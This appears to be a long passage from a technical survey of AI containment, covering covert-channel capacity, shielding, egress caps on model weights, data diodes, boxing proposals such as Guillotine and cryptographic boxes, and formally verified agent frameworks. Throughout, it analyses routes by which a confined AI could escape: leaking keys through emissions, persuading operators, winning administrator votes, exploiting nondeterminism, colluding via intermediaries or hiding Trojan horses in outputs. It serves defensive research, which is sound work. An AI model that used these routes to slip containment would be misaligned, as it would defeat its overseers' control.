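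The time needed to send S bits is S / C. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a channel of 1,000 bits per second:

8 × 10¹² / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years

At 1,000 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second. The same bound that rules out the theft of the weights still allows someone to send a password, an instruction to an accomplice or the answer to a question. It also protects the weights only if no encrypted copy has already got out, because a thief with a lost or stolen encrypted drive that holds the model needs only the key.

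To use the bound, the operator needs an upper limit on the channel's capacity, but an experiment gives only a lower limit, which is the rate achieved with particular equipment and methods. Published figures for that rate can disagree. For one channel that used radio emissions from USB, *xLED* (2017) lists 4,800 bits per second, while Choi and colleagues list 160 to 640. Achieved rates have also risen. Before the work of Staat and colleagues, the best comparable radio channel into a computer carried 2.5 bits per second and needed a transmitter of kilowatt power. Theirs was about 400 times faster and used far less power.

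An operator also has to add up the channels. If Cᵢ is the capacity of channel i, the number of bits that can leave in T seconds is at most

T × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

provided that the sum includes every channel. This is Lampson's problem again, with a room in place of an operating system.

### Shielding

Engineers counter emissions by weakening them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on emissions that give away information, and for the standards that limit them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, applies these standards to AI and describes data centres meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.

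The draft addresses most of the media in the table. Metal shielding around the secure area blocks radio, and the racks for systems that hold the weights have their own shielded enclosures. Dedicated power conditioning prevents outsiders from analysing the power line. The draft requires walls that muffle sound and forbids windows except where safety codes require them. It also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the secure area. This ban removes many of the receivers, such as phones and watches, and is probably cheaper than suppressing the signals.

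Shielding reduces capacity but doesn't bring it to zero. For a radio channel with random noise, capacity depends on the range of frequencies B and the ratio of signal power S to noise power N:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Guri measured a ratio of 30 decibels at one metre, so the signal was 1,000 times as strong as the noise. A shield that weakened the signal by 60 decibels, a factor of a million, would leave it a thousandth as strong as the noise. The capacity would fall from about 10 × B to about 0.0014 × B, a factor of nearly 7,000. If the real rate fell in proportion, 1,000 bits per second would become about one bit every seven seconds, and a 256-bit key would take about half an hour.

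A shield also blocks only the effects it was built to block. The 2026 review of threats lists a method that uses magnetic fields to send data from a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how much the shielded racks must weaken signals, or whether the full US National Security Agency specification is necessary, so the draft contains no figure from which an operator could calculate a capacity.

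### Official tolerance for slow channels

Governments accepted long ago that some leakage would remain. Loepere's thresholds of 100 bits and 1 bit per second come from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers in the 1980s. The Orange Book classed any covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed them did not seem to deserve to be called secure. It deemed channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could be very expensive.

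Neither reason has much to do with the harm a leak could cause. Short secrets did not become less valuable as terminals got faster. The thresholds applied to channels inside a computer, but they give very different results for the air-gap experiments. At 100 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years to leak, so that threshold is far stricter than protecting weights requires. The threshold of 1 bit per second is too loose for keys, as Millen objected. The USB channel of Choi and colleagues, which they aim specifically at keys, passwords and other short secrets, does not exceed it.

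### Capping what leaves a data centre

Current proposals for protecting weights apply the same arithmetic to the intended connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes by that route. This holds however clever the thief is, which makes the argument attractive for AI. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the AI company Anthropic limits outgoing data in this way.

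Thiergart and colleagues build their design around such a cap. They place the systems with direct access to the weights in isolated subnetworks, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. The limit holds even if no attempt at theft is noticed. Larger amounts of data must be moved on encrypted drives.

The operator can calculate the cap from the size of the weights in bits, S, the factor k by which a thief could compress them, and the shortest acceptable time for a theft, T:

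cap = S / (k × T)

For one terabyte of weights, no compression and ten years, this gives a cap of about 25,000 bits per second, or roughly a page of plain text every second, shared among all the model's users. If a thief could shrink the weights tenfold, the cap would have to be ten times lower. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this risk and describes strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences.

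Compression can also help the defender. Text compresses well and weights generally do not, so a data centre that compresses its answers can work under a tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model answer only a limited number of short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

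All of this works because weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that other controls are necessary where it fails. They do not specify the limits. They also list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train an imitation. A cap high enough to serve many users would let a large collection of outputs through.

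The cap can stop an AI from copying itself out through the connection, but it can't stop the AI from leaking a key. At 25,000 bits per second, a key crosses in a hundredth of a second, and the cap applies equally to keys and answers.

The draft also uses the term "air gap" loosely. The network it describes has no outside connections, but it may link several sites over encrypted long-distance lines, each with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Those lines run outside the secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is uncertain whether anyone can secure them against a state attacker.

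### One-way devices

A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, made by the Dutch company Fox Crypto, holds a certificate at level 7, the highest under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Its specification is unusually short. van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh (2023), in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target*, state that information may flow from the upstream network to the downstream network and may not flow back. In the notation of noninterference, with U for the upstream network and D for the downstream one, the second rule amounts to

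U(w) = U(w/D), for every sequence w

so nothing that the downstream side does makes a difference upstream.

This is plausible because the device is so simple. It contains no software, memory or settings. It converts light from the upstream network into an electrical signal, then back into light for the downstream network. The downstream port has a light source but cannot turn incoming light into a signal.

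Level 7 requires a formal model of the policy and a formal presentation of the high-level design, but only a semiformal description of the more detailed design. Evaluators then test the device itself. Ton (2023) records in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* that they spent all ten days of this testing trying to disturb the device physically. They measured how much a signal from the downstream side weakened before it reached the power connections. The last step, from the design to the physical device, therefore relies on measurement rather than proof. The full evaluation report is confidential.

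The certificate also leaves three conditions to the buyer:

- diodes pointing the same way must be the only connection between the two networks
- the site must protect the device as well as the more sensitive network requires
- nobody on the downstream side may be able to control the diode's power through the network, since switching it off and on would send a signal upstream.

On a strict reading, the first condition excludes every radio, sound and light channel in the table above, so the certificate assumes what someone containing an AI would most want to prove. Ton warns that the device is "critically dependent" on its surroundings, and van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh say that departing from the user guidance invalidates the security claims.

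A diode suits an AI that needs to receive data but never reply. An AI downstream of the diode can receive news and software updates but cannot send anything back through it, even confirmation that a file arrived. An AI upstream can publish results but receive nothing through it. An operator who wants to ask questions and get answers over the network needs both directions, and adding a second diode for the answers would let the AI send data out, which the first was meant to prevent. The operator could instead read the answers on a screen inside the secure area, so that a person carries them out.

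### Traffic that the gap allows

An air-gapped machine still needs software updates, new data and repairs, which people bring in from outside. Attackers have used this route far more often than anything in the table. Guri counts more than 25 reported pieces of malware aimed at highly secured or air-gapped networks, including one that reportedly reached classified networks of the US Defense Department.

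The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked the industrial controllers of uranium centrifuges in Iran. The plant's control systems were isolated from the internet, and Stuxnet reached them partly on infected USB drives that people carried in. According to Staat and colleagues, Stuxnet brought signed, trusted-looking code onto hardened controllers, so checks on the software's origin did not stop it. Its makers also revised it several times while it was in use.

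Stuxnet travelled inwards, but a drive can also carry data out. Somebody who takes ten minutes to carry a full one-terabyte drive out of the building moves data at 13 billion bits per second, 13 million times the rate of the radio channel in *RAMBO*. A specification that caps the network at 25,000 bits per second but doesn't cover drives leaves the faster route unrestricted.

Thiergart and colleagues address this mostly through procedure. Under their draft, only people with the highest clearance may enter the secure area unescorted, at least two of them must be present at all times, and visiting technicians must be escorted throughout. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights. Data from outside are held in a separate area until they pass automated screening, and people review anything the screening flags. The task force admits that reliably detecting hostile content is an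 unsolved research problem. It classifies an AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that threat for a later version.

Outgoing data is harder to control when the isolated machine runs an AI, because the operators want the AI's output, and a program they carry out on a drive could be one of Loepere's Trojan horses.

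## Boxing proposals for superintelligent AI

Proposals for boxing a superintelligent AI must assume that the AI may be better than its operators at finding channels, and that people still want its output. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) restated Lampson's confinement problem for such an AI. The title refers to a problem that the philosopher David Chalmers had posed about the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence.

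Yampolskiy defines a confined AI as one that can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever controls the confinement. An AI that does this without authorisation has escaped. The definition covers what the AI learns as well as what it sends, whereas Lampson was concerned only with leaks to the outside.

The definition is clear, but it isn't yet a specification that anyone could prove a system meets. A designer would still have to model the machine, specify what an outside observer can measure and list the authorised exchanges. Yampolskiy's protocol partly supplies that list by grading communication from free to very restricted, with multiple-choice answers among the stricter options. He claims only that the protocol might delay harm.

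Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy examined the container in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that matches people across most tasks. A careful team would test an AGI before using it, but the test may be dangerous if the AI can tamper with it, copy itself to the internet or talk the operators into something unwise. A container therefore has to keep the AI inside and the test results reliable. The paper treats the contained program as a deterministic function, one whose output depends only on its inputs, and argues that an air gap is not enough.

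Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) later wrote guidelines for sandboxing software that list three threats: information leakage, social engineering (manipulating people) and cyberattacks from inside the container. None of the proofs about kernels, processors and hypervisors covers social engineering. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of AGI containment, judged the field's language too undeveloped for practical use.

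### Guillotine

The most detailed engineering proposal is a hypervisor for AI that might threaten humanity's existence. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) believe their paper, *Guillotine*, is the first to work out AI confinement at the level of processors, memory and devices, but they report no prototype. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, the security writer Schneier (2025) presents the design as a way to enforce safety policies that otherwise lack technical backing.

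An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores, and therefore their hidden state, with the programs it supervises. Guillotine instead runs the AI's code on model cores and the supervising software on separate hypervisor cores. The two kinds of core have separate caches and memory, and no wire leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. But a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, clear its hidden state or switch it off.

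Mickens and colleagues state no theorem about this layout, but one could be based on noninterference. The theorem would be that if two states of the machine differ only in the hypervisor's private memory, and the hypervisor sends the AI the same replies at the same moments in both, then the AI observes the same thing in both. The method of Lau and colleagues could probably prove this from a circuit description, perhaps more easily than for their own chip, since the two sides share so little.

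The condition about timing matters because the AI communicates with the hypervisor. To use a device, it writes a request into a small area of shared memory and interrupts a hypervisor core, which examines the request, operates the device and returns the result. The AI may learn what else the hypervisor is doing by measuring how long the reply takes. The design limits how often the AI can interrupt the core, but it doesn't control when replies arrive.

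Guillotine's detailed isolation does not extend to graphics processors, where large models do most of their computation. Guillotine treats these processors as devices that the AI can reach only through "ports". Each port is an access token for one device, so the hypervisor receives every request. Mickens and colleagues do not describe how to isolate programs inside the graphics processor.

The design is also meant to stop an AI from improving itself, so a hypervisor core can prevent a model core from creating or changing executable code. This blocks new machine instructions, but an interpreter that is already loaded could run new code stored as ordinary data. A neural network's behaviour also depends on its weights, which are data. The paper mentions protecting the memory that holds the weights, but explains the mechanism only for executable code.

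Mickens and colleagues call for formal verification of the hypervisor's software and cite seL4 as a precedent. They want to rule out faults such as buffer overflows, memory leaks and functions that never finish. Software without these faults could still carry out a harmful request. The hypervisor is supposed to act only "if the request is reasonable", but the paper doesn't define "reasonable".

On the network, every Guillotine machine identifies itself with a certificate from an AI regulator, so that other computers can treat it as suspect. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to prevent AIs from improving one another. Two AIs could still exchange messages through an ordinary computer that both are allowed to contact.

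The system has six isolation levels. At the first, the AI uses its ports normally. At the second, it has restricted ports or extra logging. At the third, it has no ports but stays switched on for examination. The fourth cuts the power and disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the installation by fire, flooding or other physical means.

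Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but three can tighten it. If all the administrators the AI hasn't won over vote for tighter isolation, the AI needs at least five on its side to get the isolation relaxed. It also needs five to block the tightening, because if it has only four, the other three can still tighten the isolation. If the administrators' console and a hypervisor core lose contact, the system switches to the fourth level automatically.

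The table separates what the paper specifies from what existing methods could check.

| Part | What the paper specifies | What existing methods could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cores and memory | Which memory each core can reach | A proof from the circuit description |
| Software hypervisor | The route each request takes, but not which requests to refuse | A proof about the code, once somebody writes the rules |
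| Network | Encryption, certificates and refused connections | A proof that the software follows these rules |
| Levels and votes | Six levels and exact voting thresholds | Model checking |
| Kill mechanisms | The intended physical effect | Tests, except for destroying the installation |
| Misbehaviour detector | Its place in the system | Nothing until somebody defines misbehaviour |

The detector is the weakest part. It belongs to the trusted base and decides when to raise the alarm, but Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box because defining rogue behaviour is a separate problem. They also leave the formal specification of the whole machine to future regulations, which would require dangerous models to run on such hardware.

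Layers of containment are useful even without a proof, because an AI has to defeat more than one layer. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) combined the known boxing ideas into a multilevel design based on nuclear safety engineering. He regarded confinement as a poor solution on its own but a reasonable additional measure.

### What a sealed computation can learn

An AI planning to escape needs to know something about its surroundings. Dalrymple (2022), in *Side-channels*, argues that an operator can keep this information from the AI, even though it is very hard to stop information from leaking out. Someone outside a computer can use any physical effect to learn what it is computing, but a program inside can learn about its surroundings only from its inputs, provided that the machine correctly computes a fixed function of those inputs.

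Dalrymple makes the argument in words, but it corresponds to a standard result called the data-processing inequality. Let x be everything the operator supplies, including the program, and let fₙ(x) be the AI's state after n steps. For any fact W about the outside world,

I(W; fₙ(x)) ≤ I(W; x)

where I(W; x) is the number of bits of information that x carries about W. Computation cannot add information about W that was not in x. If x would have been equally likely whatever W was, the right-hand side is zero, and the AI learns nothing about W however intelligent it is. This amounts to noninterference with the roles reversed, since nothing outside makes a difference to the AI except the inputs it receives.

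The first of the argument's two premises concerns the data. Dalrymple's test is whether the inputs would be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass this test, as do simulated collisions between randomly shaped objects. Text from the web fails badly. A language model trained on it already contains information about people and computers before anyone seals the sandbox, so the argument applies only to narrower, task-specific systems.

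The second premise is that the machine is deterministic. Dalrymple would remove clocks, network functions and sources of randomness, and use error-correcting memory. Most replies to his post test this premise.

One commenter pointed out that arithmetic can reveal the hardware. Computers round fractions, so the order of addition matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If eight cores each add part of a list, the rounding errors may show how they divided it. Dalrymple replied that binary fractions are natural enough for alien computers to use them too, and that the operator could filter out details that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every such design choice still reveals a few bits of information. This objection means that x has to include the machine's rules of arithmetic, but it doesn't refute the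 inequality.

Another commenter raised Spectre, an attack that lets a sandboxed program read information from outside its sandbox. Dalrymple answered that such attacks need a clock or some other nondeterministic service. The commenter found this almost circular, since excluding all nondeterminism excludes inward leaks by definition, and added that a single overlooked source of nondeterminism could serve as a crude clock. He gave the example of Rowhammer, where the speed of memory access may affect whether bits flip. His objection is hard to answer in general, because the inequality can't establish that a real chip always computes the intended function.

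Random hardware errors are less worrying. Dalrymple cites rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and 1 to 3 million device-hours to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. That gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults for the whole run. For a run 100 times as long, the expected number is between 0.02 and 6. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) adds that truly random faults give an AI no information about the world. But faults that depend on heat, or that the program provokes, are not random in this sense, and the quoted rates do not measure how often a hostile program could cause them.

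An operator can test for determinism by running the same computation on two machines and comparing the results bit by bit. Matching results would show that the AI's state did not depend on anything that differed between the machines, although the test could miss a flaw they share. Blockchain networks already run deterministic WebAssembly programs because all their computers must reach the same result. Dalrymple thinks AI developers could run deterministic programs on graphics processors without a noticeable loss of speed.

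None of this stops information from leaving through the machine's emissions or its answers.

### Running an AI under encryption

Encryption can address the outward direction. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process encrypted data without the key. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown how to do this for arbitrary computations. If Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts and Eval does the encrypted processing, the scheme guarantees that

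Dec(Eval(F, Enc(x))) = F(x)

Here x is the AI's program with its data, and F is an interpreter that runs any program for a fixed number of steps. The host computer runs Eval, handling only encrypted data and producing an encrypted result.

The secrecy guarantee is that no efficient test can distinguish the encryptions of two programs, x and x′, of the same length. For every efficient test D,

|P(D(Enc(x)) = 1) − P(D(Enc(x′)) = 1)| ≤ ε

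where P means probability and ε is negligibly small. Christiano applies this to containment by reduction. Suppose that running the AI had an effect on the world that an efficient test could detect. Anyone could then encrypt either the AI or a harmless program, run it, look for the effect and tell which one it was. That would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI has no detectable effect.

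This guarantee does not depend on a list of physical channels. The host's memory still emits radio waves, but the signal depends on encrypted data that looks the same for any program, so the AI cannot choose a pattern that a receiver outside could interpret.

The guarantee holds only if the key stays away from the host and the AI, and if certain mathematical problems really are hard. Christiano warned that computations with the key may leak it through radiation. He suggested using a quantum computer for them or even destroying the key, which would require a new cryptographic method for revealing the final answer. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems are hard, and AI systems are getting better at attacking such assumptions. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, one on a signature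 scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither is an attack on homomorphic encryption, but an AI that needs a cryptographic box may also be unusually good at finding flaws in it.

The immediate obstacle is speed. *FHE can't save us* (2024) puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and nearly four months. The post also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a slowdown in the billions, so its range may be too low for some operations. It argues that new hardware could reduce the slowdown to 10 to 100 times under very optimistic assumptions, but that AI companies would probably not accept even that. Whoever held the keys would also control access to the AI, which the post describes as a serious danger in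 itself.

### Secrecy without a hardness assumption

Terrisse (2023), in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, wanted to remove the assumption about hard problems. Perfect secrecy means that seeing the encrypted data c does not change the probability of any program x:

P(x | c) = P(x)

Unlimited computing power doesn't help an attacker, because c contains no information about x. Terrisse planned to implement a scheme by Min Liang that needed a quantum computer but made programs at most three times slower. He also planned to check the secrecy proof with the proof assistant Coq. Even if thousands of cryptographers approved the finished box, he gave it about a 5 percent chance of having no flaw that a superintelligence could find.

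Terrisse reported in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024) that Liang's scheme could leak information about the program, and that his own repair worked only for a restricted class of quantum operations.

His next proposal, *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026), uses secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s that runs on ordinary computers. It splits the program among at least three computers so that no single one learns anything about it. To split a secret number s, the operator picks a random number a and gives computer i the value

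p(i) = s + a × i

with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number, here 7. If s = 3 and a = 2, the three computers receive 5, 0 and 2. The first computer sees only the 5. Every possible secret from 0 to 6 fits that value with exactly one choice of a, so the 5 reveals nothing. Any two computers together can work out the line and recover s.

The computers can also calculate with such numbers. Suppose the operator uses the random number 4 to split a second secret, 1, into 5, 2 and 6. Each computer adds its two values, and the results are 3, 2 and 1. These lie on a line whose value at 0 is 4, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so the method needs three computers. They must exchange messages after each multiplication to get back to a line. With these additions and multiplications, the computers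 can run any program.

Terrisse's code runs Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, about three times slower than the unprotected version. This demonstrates the method but gives little indication of how fast a large AI would run on separate machines, because all three "computers" were lists inside one program. Terrisse recommends placing real computers at least a kilometre apart, in shielded rooms, because covert channels between them could expose the secret. At that distance each exchange takes at least 3.3 microseconds, so a computation with a billion multiplications in sequence would spend almost an hour waiting for signals.

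The distance between the computers matters because the theorem does not cover their combined emissions. One computer's emissions carry no information about the AI by themselves, but an observer who picked up signals from two computers might learn something by combining them. The operator therefore again has to show that the signals are too weak to use. The basic protocol also assumes that all three computers follow the rules and have secure connections to one another.

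### Decrypting an answer

Both kinds of cryptographic box give their full guarantee only while nobody decrypts anything. Christiano wanted the AI to design another AI that was "certifiably friendly". An automatic test would check the design while it was encrypted, and the operator would decrypt a single bit showing whether it had passed. The new AI would run and send out a message only after that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, thought it very unlikely that people could verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano accepted that the test was the weak point but maintained that the quarantine was sound.

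The test works better for questions with one checkable answer. If k different answers would pass, the AI can choose among them or fail on purpose, so the result carries at most log₂(k + 1) bits if its timing is fixed. Factorising a number into primes has one correct answer, so the AI can convey at most one bit. A request for a working computer program has very many correct answers, and the AI could hide a Trojan horse in the one it returns. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano compares the situation to questioning a hostile genie through a filter that its owner controls.

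When a commenter suggested a limit of 65,536 bits, Terrisse answered that this was 8,192 characters of text, more than enough to persuade someone to open the box. He expected even 256 bits to be too many. He does not recommend running a superintelligence in his box, even with no output, and sees the box as protection in case somebody runs one anyway.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, explains why a limit on bits says little about harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, whereas a strategic AI can choose exactly that part. If the sender and the receiver know enough about each other's situation, they can both work out which fact a signal refers to without arranging it in advance. A cap on leakage then limits the harm only if it is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact, meaning the average number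 of bits needed to convey it. Suppose one person in 100 has a certain diagnosis. Whether a particular person has it carries

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

so a cap of one bit would not protect it. The argument requires a receiver who can interpret the signal, but with a boxed AI the operator may be that receiver.

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, tries to avoid this problem by preventing the AIs from communicating with humans. Several superintelligences are kept in separate boxes and check one another's work, interacting only through an auditable interface for submissions. That interface still lets information flow between them, however, and AIs with similar knowledge are the kind of senders and receivers that Schroeder de Witt describes.

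### Mathematical claims and working systems

| Proposal | Is the property mathematical? | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | No, a definition in words | A protocol on paper |
| Babcock and colleagues | No, requirements in words | Guidelines |
| Mickens and colleagues | Not yet, though the separation of cores could be | A design |
| Dalrymple | Yes, if the machine is deterministic | Deterministic runtimes for other purposes |
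| Christiano | Yes, if certain problems are hard | Homomorphic encryption that is too slow for large models |
| Terrisse | Yes, for each computer separately | A toy demonstration |

The proposals with theorems depend on a small physical part that must be secured separately, such as the machine that holds the key. Guillotine's separate cores would suit that machine well. The machine would run a short, fixed program instead of a large model, so engineers could realistically verify both its circuit and its software.

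## Verified interfaces around an AI assumed to do anything

A large AI model is too complicated to verify, but the software that acts on its output is ordinary code. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the agent framework, reads that text and performs actions such as opening a file or contacting a server. Researchers have started to prove that such a program never performs a forbidden action, whatever text the model produces.

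A proof of this kind needs no assumptions about the model's training, goals or ability. It also avoids the computation needed to reason about the model itself. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* discusses Compact Proofs, an earlier attempt to prove properties of small neural networks. The computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width increased it nearly eightfold, even for toy networks on a toy problem.

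### A procedure with no body

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the AI in its proof as a procedure with no body, meaning no code that computes its result. The paper uses Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against written conditions. The AI procedure declares only the type of its result, called Action, so the verifier has to allow for every value of that type. The theorem therefore applies equally to a faulty model, a hostile one and one more capable than any that exists.

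The type Action lists everything the AI can ask for. Consider an agent with two kinds of action: request(d), which asks the framework to contact the address d, and stop. The framework answers each action with a boundary event, which records what it did to the outside world. The event is sent(d) if the framework contacted d, and "none" if it refused or had nothing to do. A policy of "no network request outside this list" then becomes:

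if the event is sent(d), then d ∈ L

where L is the list of approved addresses. Suppose L contains a weather service and a map service. If the AI asks for a mail service, the event must be "none". The policy restricts events rather than actions, because nothing prevents the AI from asking.

In general, a policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the framework's state before a step (s), the AI's action (a), the resulting event (e) and the state afterwards (s′). It can therefore limit the number of requests, for example, but it cannot require the AI's text to be true or free of manipulation. Moon and Varshney leave such properties to other methods.

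### How the proof works

The proof compares two machines that receive the same actions. The abstract machine M defines correct behaviour in a few lines. Given request(d), it produces sent(d) if d is on the list, and "none" otherwise. The concrete machine I describes the framework's own loop in detail. One relation pairs the states of M and I that correspond, and another pairs their events. The machine I refines M if three conditions hold:

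- (R1) the initial states correspond
- (R2) whenever two states correspond and I answers an action with some event, M can answer the same action with a corresponding event, and the new states correspond too
- (R3) whenever M's half of such a matched step obeys its policy, I's half obeys the policy for the real framework.

Suppose the loop mistakenly compares only the beginning of an address with the list, so it accepts a stranger's server whose name starts like the weather service's. When the AI requests that server, I produces sent(d), but M can produce only "none". If each event corresponds only to itself, R2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof. A careless author could make R2 succeed by declaring that sent(d) corresponds to "none". R3 would then fail, because M satisfies its policy by refusing the request, while I violates the policy by sending.

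By the soundness theorem, if M obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions and I refines M, then I obeys the policy at every step, no matter which AI chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on in any run of the framework with any AI. By R1, the machines start in corresponding states. If their states correspond before action aᵢ, then by R2 M has a step for the same action after which the states correspond again. This gives a run of M with exactly the actions the AI chose. M obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, so it obeys it throughout this run, and by R3 the result carries over to I one step at a time.

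The AI may base each action on everything that has happened so far. If it chooses at random, the theorem applies to every possible outcome of those choices.

### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps. They know of no earlier proof of this kind for an agent framework. In the verified loop, the agent can take four kinds of action. The policy allows it to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only the tools on a list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. The policy has no rule about networks, but its rule about tools has the same form as the example, with tools in place of addresses.

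Dafny translates the verified loop into Python, and a small piece of unverified code passes the model's choices to it. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the program recorded only permitted events.

The rule about files shows why a policy's exact wording matters. The proof establishes that every recorded file path starts with the workspace's path. But such a path can still lead outside the workspace, for example through a link to another folder. Unless other code resolves such links first, the AI could read a file outside the workspace and the theorem would still hold.

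The rule about tools, like a limit on a WebAssembly module's imports, achieves little if an approved tool runs any command the AI writes. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a narrow set of actions. A framework with dozens of action types would need a correspondingly longer proof, and they have not yet tried one.

### Specifications that require nothing

Language models generated the PocketFlow specification and proof from a fixed template. This saves a great deal of work, but a language model could write a specification that is true of any program, and Dafny would accept it. Moon and Varshney took two precautions. The model that writes the policy sees a description of the interface but not the framework's code, so it cannot simply restate what the code does. The results then have to pass three tests:

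- Dafny can read the specification and finds no type errors within 30 seconds
- the proof fails if somebody empties its main invariant and its lemmas
- the proof fails if a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

If an emptied proof still succeeded, the specification would not be demanding anything.

They ran the process four times on two example agents, with and without hiding the code. One agent read files, and the other retrieved documents to answer questions. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Dafny then checked each path through an agent's graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

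Every specification, including one that was partly empty, passed all three tests. The template had a field for tool calls but none for the documents the second agent read. When the language model was given the code, it left the tool-call field unused, so the condition "every recorded tool call is on the list" was true because the record stayed empty. When the model was not given the code, it used the field to represent the documents, so the condition restricted something the agent actually did.

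The same fault would make the network policy useless. If the machines never add anything to their record of requests, then "every recorded request went to an approved address" is true no matter how many requests they send. Moon and Varshney conclude that their tests are necessary but not sufficient. They propose also checking that each condition applies to something in at least one possible run.

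### Programs that come with proofs

The PocketFlow proof covers the framework but not the programs an AI writes. An operator needs to know what those programs do before running them. *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes asking an AI for a phone app together with a proof that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour.

A small prototype called formal confinement works on this principle. Its code is available from Forall LLC, a contractor that applies formal methods to AI security. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition, like those in Amazon's contracts for its isolation engine, and the AI returns a program with a proof that it meets them. The program leaves the box only if the proof assistant Lean accepts the proof. For example, if the user asks for a program that doubles a number, with the postcondition y = 2x, the AI could return y := x + x. Substituting x + x for y turns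 the postcondition into x + x = 2x, which is always true, so the proof is short.

The programs are written in Imp, a toy teaching language with variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. An Imp program cannot open a file, send a message or call another program, so it satisfies Lampson's confinement rules almost automatically, as the prototype's developers acknowledge. The prototype therefore does not yet address the main difficulty, which is that the specification for a practical language would have to cover every file, connection and library that a program could use.

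The developers measured what they call the verification burden:

burden = cost of writing the proof / cost of writing the program

Writing the proof took 1.5 to 4.2 times as many tokens as writing the program. At that rate, a program that takes 10,000 tokens to write would take 25,000 to 52,000 with its proof. These figures come from a toy language, and the method did not yet work well with the models available at the time. The developers do not claim that it would contain a scheming superintelligence.

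### A proof for every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent must supply a proof with each action. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. Their contract allows the agent to commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to a named consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7.

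The contract contains a condition C that the state of the system must satisfy at every moment. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that the system might pass through state s′ if the tool runs with input i from state s. The model has to include intermediate states and changes that other people cause in the meantime. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. To use the tool, it must prove the following:

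for every active state s with view v in which C holds, D(i, s, s′) is true of at least one s′, and C holds in every such s′

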